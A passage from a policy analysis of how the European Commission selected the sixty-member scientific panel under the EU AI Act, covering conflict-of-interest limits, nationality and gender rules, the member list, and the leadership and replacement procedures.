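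The panel's rules can meet that standard, but the judgment limits how the Commission may use them. If a member has a serious conflict, excluding them only from the vote would not be enough, since the Court objected to the trial leader's presence in the discussions. The Commission also cannot always limit a restriction to the company with which the member has ties. The trial leader's sponsor stood to gain if a competing drug was refused, and an expert with shares in one AI company may similarly benefit from action against its rival.

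The risk is greatest where few people do the work. A provider could argue that a rapporteur or one of two contributors had a decisive influence on advice about its model. This argument is weaker for a qualified alert, because it needs 31 supporters and the AI Office must then assess it independently. In either case, the provider could start with the published declarations and would not need evidence of what anyone said in a meeting. The Commission would then have to show that its restrictions were sufficient.

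## How the sixty were assessed, balanced and appointed

The Commission took 260 days to choose the panel, from the application deadline on 14 September 2025 to the announcement on 1 June 2026. It has published the rules it had to follow and the names of the sixty experts, but very little about how it applied those rules to choose them.

### The assessment

The fullest public account of the assessment is in the privacy statement that the European Commission attached to the call. Unit A.3 of the AI Office was responsible for the applications. Its staff analysed them and checked them against public information such as publications, mainly to look for conflicts of interest.

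The statement rules out automated decision-making, including profiling, so officials could not let a program accept or reject applicants. It does not address whether they could use software to search or summarise the files.

Only Commission staff who needed the applications for this work had access to them, and the Commission promised not to share them with third parties unless the law required it. If it kept that promise, no outside scientist or national government read the applications, and officials had to judge for themselves whether an applicant's work had "proven scientific impact".

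The call contains no scores, weights or pass mark, and mentions neither interviews nor a selection committee. It is therefore unclear whether officials preferred an outstanding specialist in one of the eight areas of expertise to someone with solid knowledge of four. The gender rule applies only between "equally qualified" people, so officials must have compared candidates on merit, but the Commission has not explained how.

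The number of applicants is also uncertain. Zenner wrote of "hundreds" in October 2025, six weeks after the deadline. The University of Hamburg (2026) said there were more than 1,000 when it announced the appointment of its professor Judith Simon, but gave no source. The Commission gave no figure when it announced the panel. If the university is right, fewer than 6% of applicants were appointed. At the recommended length, the CVs and statements of motivation from 1,000 applicants would total about 6,000 pages, and reading them may explain some of the delay.

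Unsuccessful applicants can learn more only by asking the AI Office, under EU data protection rules, for the personal data it holds on them. This would not show how they compared with the people who were appointed.

### The nationality rules

Article 3(4) of the Implementing Regulation sets three numerical rules on nationality. They concern 30 countries: the 27 EU Member States and the three EEA-EFTA countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to both the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the European Economic Area (EEA). The EEA extends the EU's single market to these three countries.

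| Rule | What it means for 60 seats | Result in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one national of each of the 30 countries | 30 seats, if each country has a qualified applicant | 29 countries have a member |
| No more than three nationals of any of them | At most 90 people, so the cap cannot prevent a full panel | Seven countries have three |
| At least four-fifths from the 30 countries together | At least 48 seats | 49 seats |
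| Nationals of all other countries | At most 12 seats | 11 seats |

Once each of the 30 countries had one seat, the Commission had to give at least 18 more to their nationals to reach 48. It could fill the last 12 from anywhere, including Europe. The Regulation sets no cap for individual countries outside the 30, so in principle all 12 could have gone to Americans.

The rule of one to three nationals per country has two exceptions. The Commission need not appoint anyone from a country with no applicant who meets the criteria. It may also depart from the rule if following it would leave important areas of expertise uncovered.

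The second exception might also have allowed a fourth national of one country, because Article 3(4) applies it to both the minimum and the maximum. But the European Commission wrote in the recitals that there should be no more than three "in any event". Recitals help to interpret a regulation but cannot override its articles, so it is unclear whether a fourth was allowed. Neither exception applies to the four-fifths rule.

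The Regulation does not specify how to count someone with two nationalities. The Commission's list gives one country for each member.

### Switzerland and the role of governments

Switzerland belongs to EFTA but not to the EEA, so its nationals compete for the 12 seats that remain after the 48. The panel's one Swiss member, Vincent Lenders, is therefore among the 11 from outside the 30 EEA countries. Zenner mistakenly counted Swiss experts towards the 48 when he listed Switzerland with the other three EFTA countries. The Commission may have caused the confusion by writing in its announcement of the call that 80% of the experts must be from "the EU or EFTA Member States".

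Candidates applied for themselves, and the Commission alone appointed the members. The other error is Stieffatre's report in March 2025, in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, that each Member State had to nominate a candidate and that the Commission and the AI Board would choose among them. The Regulation provides for neither.

The AI Board's meetings fit this reading. The minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025) show that the AI Office told the Board about the planned call in March 2025, among other upcoming measures, but they contain nothing about a role for the Board in choosing members. When the Board discussed the panel in June 2026, the Commission presented experts it had already appointed, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*.

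Governments influenced the rules. Zenner wrote that they used their say over the Regulation to press the Commission for national quotas. But the cap of three predates the final negotiations, since the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee objected to it in its November 2024 comments on the draft.

### The sixty members

The European Commission lists the members alphabetically with their nationalities. Grouped by country, they are:

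- **Three members each (21 seats):** Belgium (Maarten Herbosch, Nicolas Moës, Karl Tuyls); France (Céline Castets-Renard, Raja Chatila, Tom David); Germany (Mario Fritz, Marius Hobbhahn, Judith Simon); Italy (Alessandro Abate, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Walter Quattrociocchi); Poland (Sebastian Cygert, Jakub Growiec, Katarzyna Wac); Spain (Javier Del Ser, Asunción Gómez-Pérez, José Hernández-Orallo); Sweden (Markus Anderljung, Fredrik Heintz, Hjalmar Wijk).
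- **Two members each (12 seats):** Austria (Matthias Samwald, Charlotte Stix); Czechia (Jana Nowaková, Ivan Zelinka); Finland (Merja Mattila, Anna Katariina Wisakanto); Lithuania (Kamilė Lukošiūtė, Mantas Mazeika); the Netherlands (Maarten de Rijke, Nandi Schoots); Romania (Roxana Radu, Bianca Vieru).
- **One member each, EU (14 seats):** Bulgaria (Veselka Boeva); Croatia (Daniel Paleka); Cyprus (Charalambos Menelaou); Denmark (Dan Saattrup Smart); Estonia (Janika Leoste); Greece (Haralambos Mouratidis); Hungary (Alexandra Abbas); Ireland (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh); Latvia (Anastasija Nikiforova); Luxembourg (Michèle Finck); Malta (Jean Gové); Portugal (Claudio Mayrink Verdun); Slovakia (Ivana Budinská); Slovenia (Emilija Stojmenova Duh).
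- **One member each, EEA-EFTA (2 seats):** Iceland (Halldóra Mogensen); Norway (Julia Mykhailiuk).
- **Other countries (11 seats):** Australia (Cassidy Nelson); Canada (Yoshua Bengio, Jassi Pannu); China (Zhijing Jin); Egypt (Sahar Abdelnabi); Switzerland (Vincent Lenders); Ukraine (Maksym Andriushchenko); the United Kingdom (Adam Gleave, Jacob Hilton); the United States (Miles Brundage, Michael Chen).

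The panel has 47 members from the EU, with all 27 states represented. Members from Iceland and Norway bring the total to 49, one more than the minimum. The five most populous EU countries each have three members, as do Belgium and Sweden.

Liechtenstein is the only one of the 30 countries without a member, although the overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu states that every EU and EEA-EFTA country has at least one. The Commission has not explained why. Liechtenstein has only about 40,000 inhabitants, so most likely no qualified person from there applied. In that case, the first exception applies and the Commission followed its rules. The other possibility is that the Commission passed over a qualified applicant because it needed the seat for a particular kind of expertise, but this is less likely because 60 seats were available.

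### Nationality and place of work

ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, announced that ten of its researchers had joined the panel and described each as "representing" a country. In fact members serve in a personal capacity and represent nobody. The Regulation uses their nationality only to balance the panel, and many of them work somewhere else:

| Member | Nationality | Place of work |
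|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Abate | Italy | Oxford |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Ireland | Cambridge |
| Lorenzo Pacchiardi | Italy | Cambridge |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Spain | Cambridge |
| Veselka Boeva | Bulgaria | Sweden |
| Michèle Finck | Luxembourg | Tübingen, Germany |
| Sahar Abdelnabi | Egypt | Tübingen, Germany |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Ukraine | Tübingen, Germany |
| Zhijing Jin | China | Toronto, with a post at a German institute |

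The first four count towards the 48 seats even though they work in the UK, while Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko work in the EU but do not count towards them. Both are affiliated with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, as is Jin.

At least five members work in Germany: Finck, Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko, Simon in Hamburg and Fritz in Saarland. If the Commission had capped membership at three per country of work, it would have had to leave out at least two of them.

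Nationality is easier to verify than residence, and it does not change when a researcher takes a job abroad during the term. But it is a poor measure of which countries' institutions and debates an expert knows well. If a Bulgarian authority needs help with an AI product, the panel's only Bulgarian might know more about Swedish practice than about Bulgarian practice.

### Gender balance

The gender rule is much weaker than the nationality rules. Article 3(5) of the Regulation requires the Commission to ensure gender balance "to the extent possible" and sets no minimum share for women or men. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the under-represented gender.

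Such ties may be rare in a field this specialised. An expert on biological weapons is hard to rank against an expert on measuring computation, and officials who consider one slightly better need not apply the preference. The Commission has not published any scores, so outsiders cannot check how often it found two candidates equal. The Regulation also leaves open whether "under-represented" refers to the panel, the applicants or the profession, although the panel is the most natural reading.

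The European Commission says it applied this preference, but its page about the panel gives no gender breakdown of members or applicants. The AI Office should be able to produce one, because it asked every applicant for their sex. Guessing from first names would be unreliable.

Some potential applicants noticed the effect of both rules early. In the comments on the forum post *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, one reader concluded that people from small European countries had "especially good odds" and that the gender goal improved women's chances too. Another worried that strong candidates might not hear of the call in time. Someone replied that a few newsletters and AI Office staff had mentioned it, but that they knew of nobody approaching specific people. A small country's seat depends on at least one qualified person hearing of the call and applying.

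### Whether the quotas cost expertise

Zenner objected to the quotas before anyone outside the Commission knew the names. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone fully prepared to deal with the most advanced AI. He wanted the Commission to use the two exceptions and look for renowned researchers, independent evaluators and younger people with practical experience.

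Judging by the membership list, the one-per-country rule accounts for at most about 16 of the 60 seats. Sixteen countries have a single member. The other 13 each have two or three, more than the rule's minimum, so the Commission would probably have chosen someone from those countries anyway. The true number is probably lower than 16 because some of the single members would have been chosen without the rule.

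The clearest example is Ireland's only member, Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an AI research centre in Cambridge. The other experts nominated him as their Chair. Luxembourg's only member, Finck, works on the regulation and governance of AI, according to the University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026). Bulgaria's only member is a professor at a Swedish university, where the research group HINTS announced her appointment in *Researcher joins European Comission's AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026).

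All three work outside their own countries, which weakens Zenner's argument about population. Luxembourg can fill its seat with one qualified national working at a leading AI laboratory anywhere in the world, even without such a laboratory of its own. But the three are a favourable sample, since universities publicise the appointments they are proud of, and their cases do not show whether the members from Malta, Cyprus and the other small countries have the practical experience Zenner wanted.

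The panel does include the kinds of people he hoped for. Hobbhahn and Stix come from the evaluator Apollo Research. Bengio, a Canadian, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for his work on neural networks.

The four-fifths rule reserved 48 seats for Europeans in a field where many leading specialists are American, British or Chinese, so it could have done more damage than the national minimums. But the Commission filled only 11 of the 12 seats open to other nationals, so the limit did not stop it from appointing one more. It may have kept the last seat as a margin for later replacements.

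The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee warned instead that some expertise in high demand may exist only in certain regions, and that access to it might need to take precedence over a cap of three per Member State. The cap could have kept such experts off the panel in the seven countries that reached it. A fourth qualified candidate from Germany or Sweden, however rare their skills, had to go on the reserve list unless the Commission was willing to rely on the disputed exception.

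The Commission has still drawn heavily on a few institutions, because the cap applies only to nationality. The University of Cambridge counts three current members of the Leverhulme Centre on the panel and two former ones, Stix and Wisakanto. All five have different nationalities, so the cap did not limit their number. Six EU countries, including the Netherlands and Austria, have two members each, which is below the cap and suggests that the Commission was not trying to fill each country's allowance. The Medical University of Vienna nonetheless emphasised in *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026) that Samwald is "one of only two members from Austria".

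The published evidence does not support either objection, but a fair test would need information about the candidates who were not appointed. If a leading evaluator lost a seat to a weaker candidate because of nationality, that person's name is on an unpublished reserve list. The European Commission says the members' expertise covers all eight areas in the call, but does not give the number of experts in each.

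### The Chair and Vice-Chair

Under Article 5 of the Regulation, the panel's members recommend a Chair and a Vice-Chair from among themselves by a simple majority of all members, which is 31 votes, the same number an alert needs. The Commission then makes the appointments, and the Regulation does not expressly require it to follow the recommendation. The nationality and gender rules do not apply to these two posts.

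The Commission has not published the votes that led to the nominations of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës, or the names of any other candidates. On its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, it still described the two men as nominated, but Uuk called them Chair and Vice-Chair when he reported on their meeting with the Advisory Forum on 16 November.

The Chair advises on who takes on each task. If at least three members ask for a hearing with companies, researchers or other outsiders, he may ask the secretariat to organise one. Members must respond to his requests. He cannot issue a qualified alert alone, and his vote carries no extra weight in the majority required for one.

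### Reserve list, dismissal and replacement

The reserve list of qualified applicants without a seat is valid until the panel's term ends in 2028. The Regulation does not require the Commission to rank them or publish their names, and the Commission has not disclosed how many there are. If more than 1,000 people applied, there could be hundreds. People on the list have no duties and no right to a seat, and when it expires the AI Office will no longer keep their application data.

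The Commission may dismiss a member who no longer meets the independence rules or who breaches confidentiality. In the call, the Commission added that a member who can no longer contribute effectively to the panel's deliberations may also have to leave, a ground that is not in the Regulation. Article 4 of the Regulation gives the other members no vote on a dismissal. It treats resignation the same way as dismissal, so the same replacement procedure applies.

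A replacement serves only for the rest of the term. The Commission chooses replacements from the reserve list or, where necessary, opens a new call. It must "aim to ensure" continuity of expertise, geographical representation and gender balance, which is weaker than the rules for the original selection.

These aims can conflict. If Malta's only member resigned, the Commission would first want another Maltese expert, but the list may have none, or only one with a different specialism. The Commission could then choose someone from another country with the same expertise as the departing member. If it also applies the cap of three to replacements, it could choose a Dutch expert but not a German or French one.

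The four-fifths rule leaves little room for such changes. It requires at least 48 members from the 30 countries, and the panel has 49, so the Commission can replace only one of them with an expert from elsewhere, such as the United States or Switzerland.
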